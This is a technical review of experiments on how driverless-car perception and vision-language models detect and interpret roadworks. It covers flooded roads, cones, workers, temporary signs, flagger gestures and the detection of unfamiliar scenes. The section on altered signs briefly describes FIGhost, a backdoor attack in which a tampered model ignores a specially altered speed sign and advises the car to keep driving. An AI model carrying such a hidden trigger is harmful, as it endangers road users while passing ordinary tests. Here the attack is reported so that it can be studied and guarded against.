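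After training, the models recognised about 99% of the floods but got both the flood and its depth grade right only 77% to 79% of the time. In about one flood in five, they found the water but misjudged its depth, which is an interpretation failure. The largest model was no better at this than a model half its size. Before training, the largest model recognised 98% of the floods but graded only 70% correctly, so training on depth narrowed the gap between recognising floods and grading them but did not close it.

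The models could perform worse on the road. They estimate depth from objects of known size, such as tyres, kerbs and pedestrians, and an empty street at night may have none. Only 2,326 of the 6,000 pictures came from dashboard cameras, while the rest came from roadside cameras, pedestrians and drones. The annotators seem to have judged depth from the pictures alone, so the score measures agreement with human estimates rather than with measured depths. The score also counts all wrong grades equally, although calling a deep flood mild is far more dangerous than the reverse.

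*Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a small vision-language model judged how wet the road was from four- to seven-second clips recorded by fixed roadside cameras. When asked a simple question, the model identified none of the flooded roads. Its accuracy on them rose to 58% when the prompt gave a detailed list of things to check, such as pooled water, partly submerged tyres and long plumes of spray, and told it to choose "flooded" when in doubt.

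The instruction to prefer "flooded" probably explains some of that gain but not all of it, because accuracy on roads that were fully wet but not flooded also rose, from 23% to 57%. Yang and colleagues list only 18 flooded clips, and their figure of 57.89% corresponds to 11 out of 19. Many of their cues, such as spray, also depend on other vehicles, so the first car to reach a flood or a slab of wet concrete would not have them.

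Grip is separate from depth. A wet road can support a car but double its braking distance, while fresh concrete can stop a car because its wheels sink in. Zhou and colleagues assign each type and grade of road condition a friction value, which their software uses to calculate a safe speed and stopping distance. With the larger language models, the stopping distances were right at least 97% of the time. But this tested only the calculation, in a simulator, and did not measure real tyres on real roads. If the surface is misidentified from the camera image, the stopping distance will be wrong too. At 40 mph, mistaking a friction value of 0.4 for 0.7 gives a predicted stopping distance of 32 metres when the car needs 50.

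Other methods use the sound of the tyres to estimate how wet the road is. This can help a car slow down in the rain, but it comes too late to avoid wet concrete, because the tyres are already on it.

### No road benchmark for wet concrete

No public road-driving benchmark seems to label wet concrete. Zhou and colleagues' data cover floods, snow and obstacles, and Yang and colleagues' data cover water, snow and ice. Liu and colleagues' network sorts work-zone pixels into six roles, none of which covers ground that is flat but soft. The closest label, from Karnekar and colleagues, is for a robot on a building site and may describe a different stage of the work.

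A network trained on the existing road data therefore has no correct label for wet concrete. It will classify a fresh slab as road, off-road ground or another of its categories, unless separate software detects that the scene is unfamiliar. High scores on wet and flooded roads do not show that a network can recognise wet concrete, because the ground under the water in those pictures is usually firm.

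A useful test set would show the same slabs an hour, a day and a week after pouring, in sun and rain, from the distances at which a car has to start braking. Researchers could then mask the forms, cones and workers in some of the images. If accuracy then fell sharply, the network would have been relying on the surroundings, and it would probably fail at a slab with a missing cone.

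## Experiments on detecting cones, barriers and workers

Several public road datasets include labels for the cones, barriers and workers that usually surround wet concrete. A car that recognises these early enough does not need to determine whether the concrete is wet.

### How a dataset becomes an experiment

Researchers first collect camera images or lidar scans from real roads. People then mark each object of interest with a box or an outline and label it, for example as a cone or a worker. The researchers train a detector on most of this material, then run it on the rest, called the test set, and score the results. They keep the test set out of training so that the detector cannot score well by memorising it.

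For years, researchers had too little work-zone footage to draw on. Shi and Rajkumar's *Work Zone Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* added work-zone labels to nuScenes, but that dataset has only 19 work-zone sequences. If researchers held back a fifth of them for testing, the score would depend on about four sequences.

*ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger collection of images. The researchers took 2,338 photographs while driving around Pittsburgh, then used software to search 45 million frames of road-inspection video from other cities. The software flagged about 100,000, of which they kept 5,078. The resulting 7,416 images come from 18 US cities and have labels for 15 types of object, including cones, drums, barriers, fences, arrow boards and workers. The version presented at a computer-vision conference (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has 9,650 images.

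The search may have made the dataset easier than real roads. It used Detic, a general-purpose detector, and a second detector trained to find cones. Human reviewers saw only frames in which at least one detector had found something, so the most confusing work zones may be missing.

### Detectors with and without work-zone training

An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for objects named in text, so in principle it can look for an arrow board without any training on arrow boards. The first three detectors in the table work roughly this way, and the others were trained on ROADWork. All scores are average precision (AP) for pixel outlines rather than boxes, and AP50 requires an overlap of only 0.5.

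| Detector | Training on work zones | AP | AP50 | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG-LLaVA | None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenSeeD | None | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Detic | None | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | ROADWork | 29.9 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork | 36.4 | 55.2 | 20.2 |
| Mask DINO | ROADWork, with labels copied to nearby video frames | 39.0 | 58.8 | 22.1 |
| Mask DINO, retrained in 2026 | ROADWork and simulated images | 43.2 | 59.7 | 21.0 |

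Part of the open-vocabulary detectors' problem was that they misnamed objects. Ghosh and colleagues used Detic's outlines as a starting point for some of their own labels, but discarded its category names because so many were wrong. A detector that outlines a drum but labels it a dustbin gets no credit, although a car would still steer around the object. In a car, the wrong label would be an interpretation failure rather than a detection failure.

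A shortage of training examples explains much of the gap. Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, improved from 6.6 to 37.9 AP after training on ROADWork, and its scores on two ordinary driving datasets did not fall.

### What a score of 30 means

Very different detectors can get the same AP, because it is an average over levels of recall, ten overlap requirements and all the types of object. A score of 30 therefore doesn't simply mean that a detector finds 30% of the cones. One detector might find 30% of the objects without any false alarms. A second might find every object, but seven in ten of its detections would be false alarms. A third might find every object without false alarms, but its outlines would overlap the true ones by only 0.62, which satisfies three of the ten overlap requirements. All three would score about 30. A car using the first could drive into closures, and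 a car using the second would keep braking for nothing. The third would be nearly ideal on the road, because planning a path rarely requires the exact edge of a cone.

Mask R-CNN scored 29.9, and its AP50 is 48.3. Even with the most lenient overlap requirement, it therefore misses many objects, raises many false alarms, or both. Unlike the third detector, it has faults other than loose outlines, which alone would leave its AP50 close to 100.

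It does worst on small objects, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. For the camera described in the previous section, a cone 70 centimetres tall and on average 25 centimetres wide counts as small beyond about 26 metres. A car travelling at 40 mph needs more distance than that to stop, even on a dry road, so it has to start braking while the first cones of a closure still count as small.

AP also gives each type of object equal weight, however common it is. The first release of ROADWork has 20,261 labelled cones, 4,060 workers and 143 police officers, but poor results on police officers lower the overall score as much as equally poor results on cones.

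### Newer scores on the same images

In October 2026 Xie and colleagues retrained two of the 2024 baseline detectors on ROADWork. Mask R-CNN scored 30.2 and Mask DINO 38.0, close to the original results. Adding simulated work-zone images to the training data raised the scores to 35.6 and 43.2. Mask DINO's 43.2 seems to be the best published score on this test so far.

The improvement in finding objects is smaller than these totals suggest. At an overlap of 0.5, Mask DINO gained 4.0 points and Mask R-CNN only 1.4. Mask R-CNN's total rose by 5.3 points, although its score rose by only 2.5 for small objects and 1.0 for medium ones, and fell for large ones. This is possible because the total is not a simple average of the three, but it is unusual enough to justify repeating the experiment. Xie and colleagues attribute the loss on large objects to the simulator's lack of work vehicles.

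### Other cities, bad weather and darkness

Most of the original ROADWork images were taken in daylight and fair weather. To test the detectors in other conditions, Ghosh and colleagues collected 157 images in Pittsburgh that include rain, fog, snow and darkness. Mask DINO scored 38.0 on these, about the same as on the main test set. It scored only 30.1 on 308 images from rural roads and highways, and 29.4 on images from the front camera of a Pittsburgh bus.

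A different road or camera therefore seems to have caused more trouble than bad weather. But 157 images are too few to separate the effects of snow and darkness, and Pittsburgh supplied more of the training images than any other city. The rural images also came from a dashcam whose lens distorted the picture, so the lower score may have little to do with rural roads.

New cities are a clearer problem for detectors. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on images from Pittsburgh alone. When they added images from the other cities to its training data, its score across all cities rose by 7.4 points. They also tried methods that adapt a detector to new cities using unlabelled images, but these helped little. The adapted detector still scored 5.4 points lower on cones and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels (upright striped boards) than a detector trained on labelled images from those cities.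 A company that expands to a new city probably needs labelled images of that city's roadworks.

### Finding and describing a whole work zone

Ghosh and colleagues looked for work zones in two other large driving datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary. Since a single cone could just be standing in a car park, they counted an image only if it contained at least three work-zone objects, of at least two types, covering at least 10% of the picture.

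| Detector supplying the objects | Work zones found in BDD100K | Share of flagged images that were correct | Work zones found in Mapillary | Share of flagged images that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 32 | 52% | 125 | 43% |
| Mask R-CNN trained on ROADWork | 411 | 85% | 558 | 77% |

The trained detector found work zones in Europe and Asia even though all its work-zone training images were American. However, these figures leave out the work zones it missed, and the 10% requirement suits an archive search better than a moving car. In a full-HD image from the camera described above, a truck 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres tall fills 10% of the image only when it is within about 12 metres.

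ROADWork also tests whether vision-language models can describe a scene. One annotator wrote a reference description of each image in a fixed vocabulary, such as "Workers on right side of road". The researchers compared the models' descriptions with the annotator's using SPICE, a score based on whether two texts contain the same objects, attributes and relations.

LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, scored 9.9 without training, and its description of one work zone included a handbag. Training on the reference descriptions raised its score to 42.7, but it still described objects that were not in the image. Adding a detector's list of the objects in the image reduced these errors and raised the score to 46.6. With a list made by people, the score reached 49.9. Perfect detection would therefore add only about three points, so most of the remaining gap must come from other differences,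 such as where the model places objects and how it words the description.

Some of LLaVA's improvement came from a change in style. After training on ROADWork, it also scored higher on most measures for descriptions of everyday photographs, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to its terser wording. Differences in wording probably also lowered the scores of two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On METEOR, a score based on matching words, they got 16.4 and 13.2, compared with 11.0 for LLaVA before training on ROADWork and 24.7 after. They could have described a work zone correctly in their own words and still scored badly. Both models are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the abilities of current models.

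### Camera, lidar and both on a German motorway

ROADWork's images come from single cameras, so they cannot be used to measure how much lidar helps. For the recorded half of WorkIng, Xie and colleagues drove a car with six cameras and a lidar along 32 km of German motorway, 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night. The route ran through a construction site 6 to 7 km long, where one carriageway was closed and all traffic crossed to the other. People drew 227,399 three-dimensional boxes in more than 12,000 frames.

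The researchers divided each recording into 50 stretches and used 80% for training, 10% to check progress and 10% for the final test. They trained separate day and night versions of a lidar detector (CenterPoint), a camera detector (PETR) and a detector that combines both sensors (BEVFusion). They matched predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres rather than by overlap. The table gives average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100, with dashes where the night recording had too few examples.

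| Class | Lidar, day | Camera, day | Both, day | Lidar, night | Camera, night | Both, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or van | 95 | 60 | 95 | 88 | 43 | 93 |
| Truck | 89 | 47 | 85 | 87 | 57 | 85 |
| Bus | 37 | 18 | 37 | – | – | – |
| Trailer | 87 | 39 | 83 | 44 | 1 | 42 |
| Barrier | 86 | 39 | 80 | 92 | 30 | 90 |
| Motorcycle or bicycle | 68 | 45 | 80 | – | – | – |
| Pedestrian | 71 | 12 | 64 | – | – | – |
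| **Average AP** | 76 | 37 | 75 | 78 | 33 | 78 |
| **Average position error (m)** | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| **NDS** | 79.4 | 43.5 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 44.0 | 77.7 |

NDS is a score that combines AP with errors in position, size and direction. Barrier is the only class for work-zone equipment, so cones have no separate result.

The camera detector has to estimate distance from the images, and a box too far from the object counts as a miss, so its low scores do not mean that it failed to find most of the objects. Even the boxes that matched an object were off by 0.87 metres on average. An error of that size is a problem for a planner because it can put a barrier on the wrong side of a lane line.

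Lidar's average score is slightly higher at night because the night average leaves out three difficult classes. For the four classes with scores in both recordings, the lidar average fell from 89 by day to 78 at night, the camera average from 46 to 33 and the combined average from 86 to 78. Most of the fall for lidar comes from trailers, of which the night recording has only 48. Without trailers, the lidar average was 90 by day and 89 at night, while the camera average fell from 49 to 43. Darkness affected lidar less, as expected, since it supplies its own light.

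Adding cameras to lidar did not improve the average, probably because there was too little training data. When the researchers added ordinary driving recordings and simulated work zones to that data, the combined detector scored 83 by day and 88 by night, compared with 79 and 86 for lidar alone.

### A single construction site

The main weakness of WorkIng, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only one construction site. The test stretches lie on the same road as the training stretches, and the daytime test stretches average less than 400 metres. A barrier near the boundary between two stretches could appear in both training and test frames. The scores therefore measure how well a detector performs on other parts of the same site.

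To test whether general driving data was enough, the researchers also trained the detectors on DrivIng, a set of ordinary road recordings made with similar sensors. In daytime motorway tests, the lidar detector's average fell from 76 to 45, the camera detector's from 37 to 11, and the combined detector's from 75 to 8. Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors need work-zone data.

Barriers explain only part of the drop, because they are one of seven classes in the daytime average. If the lidar detector had found no barriers and done equally well on everything else, its average would have fallen only to 64. The rest of the drop must come from vehicles and people, which also appear on ordinary roads. Some of the apparent benefit of work-zone data may therefore come from training on this particular motorway.

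The scores also cover only objects within 54 metres in each direction. The Xiaomi car that hit a barrier in Anhui was travelling at 116 km/h. By the formula in the previous section, a car at that speed needs about 92 metres to stop on a dry road, so a detector with a perfect score on WorkIng could still find the barrier too late for the car to stop.

### More sites, fewer kinds of object

Sural, Sahu and Rajkumar recorded many more US sites for *WorkZone3D* (2026), with six lidars and three cameras on one vehicle. According to *WZPlanner*, the recordings include night, rain and snow but label only three types of work-zone object: cones, barrels and other channelling devices. The dataset therefore cannot be used to test whether a car detects workers. A smaller dataset, described in *Framework and Multi-modal Dataset for Roadwork Zone Detection and Geo-localization* (2026), has about 1,300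 real lidar scans and two types of work-zone object.

WorkZone3D covers so much because software made its labels. A camera-based detector outlines each object, and the software finds the lidar points inside the outline and places a standard-sized box around them. The researchers compared this method with hand-made labels for 25 samples. If the software overlooks a distant cone, the cone has no label, and a detector that misses the same cone is not penalised.

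Automatic labels can also be less precise. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the human-drawn outlines in ROADWork with ones that software generated from human-drawn boxes. Mask R-CNN scored 24.7 when trained on the generated outlines, down from 29.9 with the human-drawn ones. Its score fell by 26.9 points for arrow boards, but only 1.2 for workers.

*WorkZone3D* reports that combining camera and lidar is critical for locating small, distant objects. Lidar did well alone in the WorkIng test, but that test covered only nearby objects and used unusually dense lidar, so the two results are compatible.

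### From a detection score to a safer road

A detector with a mediocre AP for cones can still recognise lane closures reliably, because it does not need to find every cone. If it has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 cones, independently of the others, it will find at least five more than 99% of the time, which may be enough to reveal the line. A moving car also gets many images of the same row, while AP treats each image separately.

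The calculation is too optimistic if the misses have a common cause. Low sun or an unfamiliar cone design can make the detector miss the whole row at once, and the farthest cones all appear small, so it may miss them together. A high AP also doesn't guarantee that a car will stay out of a coned-off area. Waymo's cars in the Bay Area may have detected the cones without recognising the boundary they formed, in which case a better cone detector would not have kept them out.

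It is also unclear how far these results apply to robotaxis. The detectors are academic models trained on thousands of images, while a company like Waymo can use recordings from millions of miles of driving. No robotaxi company seems to have published a score on ROADWork or WorkIng. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that commercial cars miss cones, although small, distant objects and unfamiliar cities are probably harder for those cars too.

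Software that misses one cone in a row can still detect the closure from the others, but it has no such backup if it misses a worker standing alone. California's DMV restricted Waymo because of the danger to people in the closed lanes, but WorkIng provides little evidence about this risk. Its daytime recording contains 53 pedestrians, so the test set probably had about five if they were spread evenly. The night recording contains two, and Xie and colleagues left pedestrians out of the night scores.

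## Experiments on reading temporary signs, arrow boards and human signals

A worker standing alone in the road is often there to direct traffic. The car has to detect the worker and the sign they are holding, work out what the sign means, and obey it.

### From finding a sign to obeying it

Suppose a sign marks a ramp on the car's route as closed. Farther on, a worker holds a paddle with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. The car needs five steps to handle each one.

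| Step | Ramp-closure sign | Worker's paddle | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it | Pick out the sign near the ramp | Pick out the paddle in the worker's hand | Detection |
| Read it | Recognise the words "ramp closed" | Tell STOP from SLOW | Interpretation |
| Decide whether it applies | Connect the sign with this ramp and not the next | Check that the paddle faces this lane | Interpretation |
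| Settle conflicts | Trust the sign over a map that shows the ramp as open | Obey the worker even if a traffic light is green | Interpretation |
| Act | Take another route | Stop, wait and go at the right time | Decision |

If a system gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it handles 77% of signs correctly. Most experiments test one step on separate images. A car could do worse than it does in these tests because a later step can fail, or better because it sees the same sign many times as it approaches. The Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix could have failed at any of the first four steps.

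### What official rules prescribe

The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the roadworks part of the US federal manual on traffic signs and devices, requires most temporary warning signs to be orange diamonds with black lettering. When crews close an exit ramp, they should place an orange EXIT CLOSED panel diagonally across the existing exit sign. The software may still be able to read the familiar sign underneath, but the panel reverses its meaning.

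If roadworks change a rule such as the speed limit, crews must remove or cover the permanent sign, but the car's map may still hold the old limit. On shorter jobs, permanent signs or markings that point the wrong way may stay visible. Crews should then add devices that emphasise the right path, and the software has to give those devices priority.

A taper is a slanting row of cones or similar devices that moves traffic out of a lane, and its recommended minimum length increases with speed. For a lane W feet wide and a speed of S mph, that length in feet is WS²/60 at up to 40 mph and WS from 45 mph. The table applies these formulas to a 12-foot lane and converts the results to metres.

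| Speed | Taper length | Largest gap between cones in the taper | Largest gap alongside the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 38 m | 8 m | 15 m |
| 40 mph | 98 m | 12 m | 24 m |
| 65 mph | 238 m | 20 m | 40 m |

On a 65 mph freeway, about eight cars could fit nose to tail between two correctly placed cones. When crews use three warning signs on a freeway, the recommended position for the first is about 1.6 km before the taper. A car travelling at 65 mph passes that sign 54 seconds before it reaches the cones, so its software has to keep the warning in memory for almost a minute.

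An arrow board is a panel of yellow lights, usually mounted on a trailer or truck. Crews may use its arrow or chevron only for lane closures on multilane roads. For work on the shoulder, they must use a caution pattern, which does not direct drivers to change lanes. In flashing mode, the lights flash 25 to 40 times a minute and may be off for up to half of each cycle, or 1.2 seconds at the slowest rate. Software that relies on a single frame could mistake a working board for one that is switched off.

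According to a comparison by Xie and colleagues, Germany's temporary warning signs are white triangles with a red border, like its permanent ones, but its temporary lane markings are yellow. US temporary markings use the same white and yellow as permanent ones. Software trained in the US may learn to recognise roadworks by the colour orange, which German warning signs lack. It may also misread German yellow lines, which take priority over white ones, because yellow lines on US roads usually separate opposing traffic.

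Signs also vary within a country. *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), guidance from California's transport department (Caltrans), encourages road agencies to use consistent sign types, spacing and mounting heights, and to mark where roadworks end.

### Finding and reading signs in ROADWork

ROADWork, the collection of US work-zone images, has labels for 8,242 temporary signs. They carry 62 kinds of graphic, such as arrows, and 360 kinds of text, most of them rare. Ghosh and colleagues first tested whether detectors could find signs and tell their graphics apart, replacing the single label "sign" with 49 categories, one of which combined the rarest graphics.

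| Detector | AP | AP50 | AP, small signs | AP, large signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD, no work-zone training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Detic, no work-zone training | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, trained on ROADWork | 17.6 | 26.2 | 11.3 | 36.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, with pasted signs added | 25.0 | 34.6 | 11.0 | 46.8 |

For the last version, the researchers pasted cut-out signs into other training images so that the detector saw rare graphics more often. It scored 25.0, which is 23.9 points more than Detic but still low, partly because a rare graphic counts as much in the score as a common arrow. Pasting did not help with small signs, which a car has to recognise early.

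The reading test used Glass, a program that finds and reads text in photographs. Its score is based on edit distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the program's text into the true text. Dividing this by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance (NED), and the score is 1 − NED. Glass read one "Keep Right" sign as "Keep Bight", which has one wrong character in ten and so scores 90%.

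Glass scored 65.4% on its own and 79.6% when a detector first found each sign and the software cut it out and enlarged it three times. The share of words that Glass read perfectly rose much less, from 56.0% to 59.6%.

Edit distance is a poor measure of how dangerous a misreading is. Software could easily correct "Keep Bight" to "Keep Right". But reading "RIGHT LANE CLOSED" as "LEFT LANE CLOSED" scores 76%, close to the average in this experiment, and could send the car into the closed lane.

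For signs that cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging them raised the share of perfectly read words from 13.2% to 32.3%. The edit-distance score for these signs reached 81.3%, higher than for signs overall. This high score is hard to reconcile with Glass recovering less than half of the letters on these signs, so the word score is probably more reliable.

A worker's paddle is at least 46 centimetres wide. In images from the camera described earlier, a paddle of that size is less than 32 pixels wide beyond about 29 metres. A car travelling at 40 mph has to start braking farther away than that to stop in time, even on a dry road. Colour can help, because the STOP side is red and the SLOW side is orange.

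Software may miss temporary speed limit signs more often than it misreads them. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* describes a test on 35 minutes of driving. The system never reported a wrong speed and raised one false alarm, but its recall of 53.85% and precision of 95.45% correspond to finding only 21 of 39 limits. Digital maps often lack temporary limits, so a car that missed the sign might have no other source for the lower limit.

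### Working out what a sign means

Vision-language models can in principle explain signs they have never seen. *SignReasoner* (2026) reports a test of several openly available models that had not been trained on the task. The best, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0% of signs correctly, and a version about a tenth of its size described 54.1% correctly. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the test covers only the meaning of signs, not whether a car would obey them.

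A car can end up in the wrong lane even when its model describes a sign correctly. Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Regulate*, argue that whether a rule applies depends on how the sign relates to the lanes around it. Using MapDR, a dataset that links each sign's rules to the lanes they govern, they found that training a model to reason step by step made it more accurate. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a similar task, in which a model has to pick the lane that a given sign controls. The ramp-closure sign is the simplest example of this problem, since a car that connects it with the wrong ramp will drive into the closure.

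A model may also give a driving answer without relying much on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) changed the weather in road scenes and found that models often kept the same answer. Sometimes that is right, because a car should stop for a STOP paddle in any weather, but some answers also stayed the same when the hazard had changed. The models handled rewording well but negation badly, and could confuse whether a vehicle should or should not stop. Engineers can avoid the negation errors by always asking the question in the same form, but this does not fix a model's weak reliance on the image.

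### Flaggers and police officers

A STOP/SLOW paddle is harder to interpret than a fixed sign because its message changes. While a worker turns it, the paddle is briefly edge-on to the camera, and the software cannot read either word.

The SLOW paddle also has two meanings under FHWA rules. A worker shows it to moving traffic to slow it down, and may also move the free hand up and down with the palm facing down. The worker also shows it to stopped traffic as a signal to go, while waving the cars on with the free hand. The software therefore has to track the free hand as well as the paddle, and record whether the car has already been told to stop.

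*RSC-GestureNet* (2026), a study of Chinese police hand signals, explains that software has to recognise the signals from continuous video, using only past frames, and without switching commands as the officer's arms pass through intermediate positions. Waiting for several matching frames makes the result steadier but delays the car's response. At 25 mph and 30 frames a second, a car travels 3.7 metres in ten frames. A cautious design would accept a stop signal quickly but require more evidence before letting the car move off.

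In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three models on eight short videos. One actor stood against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera, and made gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". The models assigned one of nine labels to each group of eight frames. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and its highest possible value is 1.

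| Source of the answers | Share correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers' descriptions | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 groups, so its 33% score probably reflects little more than how often "stop" was the right answer. A car with that bias would be fairly safe on approach, but it would remain stopped when a worker waved it on. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", the gesture for calling a taxi, 53 times.

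The comparison favours the drivers, who had seen the full videos. The models were given eight frames, which last just over a quarter of a second, often too short to show a whole gesture. But the models also failed to identify "reverse" when given the whole clip. Bossen and colleagues chose small models that could run without an internet connection, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models. The setting was also much easier than a road, where the person may be 50 metres away among other workers.

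More realistic data are scarce. Bossen and colleagues also filmed police directing traffic during a bicycle race, but did not use those 18 videos in the test. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, describes a set of 21 staged videos of Chinese police gestures, some of them filmed indoors. To give the software more time to gather evidence, the labels in this set start after each gesture has begun, which may teach the software to respond late.

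The car also has to decide whose gestures to obey, because a flagger's wave is an order but a pedestrian's may be a greeting. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a review that covers driverless cars' failures to follow police gestures, recommends passing any doubt about a person's authority to the planner, which could then slow the car while the software gathers more evidence. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes adding sound, because camera-based models do not yet read gestures reliably enough.

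### Altered and misleading signs

Wear or vandalism causes most alterations to signs. Ghosh and colleagues found that dirt, graffiti and objects in the way caused reading errors even on nearby signs. Some intact signs can also mislead a car because they are meant only for pedestrians or delivery drivers, or make sense only together with another sign.

Deliberate manipulation can be harder to notice. *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack in which a tampered model behaves normally until a sign with a particular alteration appears. In one example, the model read an ordinary speed-limit sign correctly, but when shown the altered one, it reported no sign and advised the car to keep driving as before. Ordinary test images would not reveal this fault because they do not contain the alteration.

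Software can compare a permanent sign with a stored map, which offers some protection if someone has altered the sign. The map helps much less with a temporary sign that isn't on it. Nearby cones, workers and other signs can provide a second check, but the software may have no such check for a ramp-closure sign that stands alone.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving off

A car can read a signal correctly and still fail to obey it. For example, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because cars had stopped or slowed for school buses but set off before the buses' signals had ended.

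Waymo explained in the recall report published by NHTSA that its cars are also designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move. The car had responded to the signal, but the software then gave more weight to clearing the road than to staying still. The error was in the decision, although a wrong prediction of what the bus would do next may have triggered it.

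The rule about not blocking priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The change to prediction therefore affected how the cars obeyed a signal they could already recognise. Waymo identified the first case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

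Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the earlier version on 3,067 cars. The new version no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. A similar conflict could arise at roadworks, where a car waiting at a STOP paddle might block a truck that needs to enter the site. A track test has to continue until the worker turns the paddle, because a test that ended when the car stopped would miss this fault.

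## Can the car tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

The signs, cones and gestures in these experiments all had labels in a training dataset. A car will also meet unlabelled things, and engineers cannot list them all in advance. Researchers have therefore built novelty detectors, which are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data (called out-of-distribution inputs) so that a car can take more care even when no label fits.

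### Why a network can be confidently wrong

For each pixel, a segmentation network calculates a raw score for every category in its training data. A formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The network's probabilities for a pixel always add up to 100%, and "none of these" is not among the categories. If the pixel shows a sofa, the network still divides the full 100% among road, car, person and the other categories. Training rewards high confidence on familiar pictures but does not require low confidence on unfamiliar ones. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they were not trained on.

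In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed a chair on a road, and a network using lidar data labelled it "other vehicle" with high certainty. That mistake may do little harm, because a planner avoids vehicles too, but labelling wet concrete as road with the same certainty would be dangerous.

### Ways to measure novelty

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest class probability. Suppose a network with three categories scores a pixel 5 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for barrier. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The highest probability is 148.4/158.5, or 94%, so the novelty score is a low 0.06.

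The energy score uses the same sum but does not divide by it:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

For this pixel, E = −ln 158.5 = −5.07. A higher energy (closer to zero, or positive) suggests a less familiar input. The table compares this pixel with two others.

| Pixel | Road | Pavement | Barrier | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 5 | 2 | 1 | 94% | −5.07 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1 | −2 | −3 | 94% | −1.07 |
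| Edge between road and pavement | 5 | 5 | 1 | 50% | −5.70 |

The unfamiliar object matches every category poorly. Softmax doesn't show this, because it depends only on the differences between scores, but energy does. Energy also avoids a false alarm at the kerb, where the network gives two familiar categories similarly high scores. Neither method can detect a wet slab that gets the same scores as ordinary road.

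Another method compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If one network gives a pixel a 99% probability of being road and another gives it a 99% probability of being pavement, the average is 50% for each category. The average would be the same if both networks gave each category 50%, but that would suggest the pixel is ambiguous. Only disagreement between the networks suggests that it is unfamiliar. This method can fail because networks trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake.

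Reconstruction methods use a network's labels to draw a new image of the scene, then compare it with the original. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) cites the observation behind this approach, that networks give unfamiliar objects spurious labels. An image drawn from those labels will differ from the original where the objects appear. Some later versions learn to reconstruct only the road.

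The newest methods use large models that have learned general visual features from many unlabelled images. The model converts each small patch of an image into a long list of numbers, and similar-looking patches get similar lists. PixOOD, one such method, stores 1,000 typical examples for each known category and measures how far a new patch is from the nearest one. It flags a patch that doesn't plausibly fit any known category.

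*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares published results on two tests with unusual objects on the road. The scores in the table are average precision (AP), calculated over pixels. The scores for random guessing are based on the share of obstacle pixels in each test, which Chan and colleagues report.

| Method | AP, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | AP, Lost and Found |
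|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Disagreement between networks | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Energy, with extra training (PEBAL) | 5.0 | – |
| Highest class probability | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Reconstruction of the whole image | 37.7 | 57.1 |
| Reconstruction of the road (DaCUP) | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Large pretrained model (PixOOD) | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| Rejection by every known category (RbA) | 95.1 | 79.3 |

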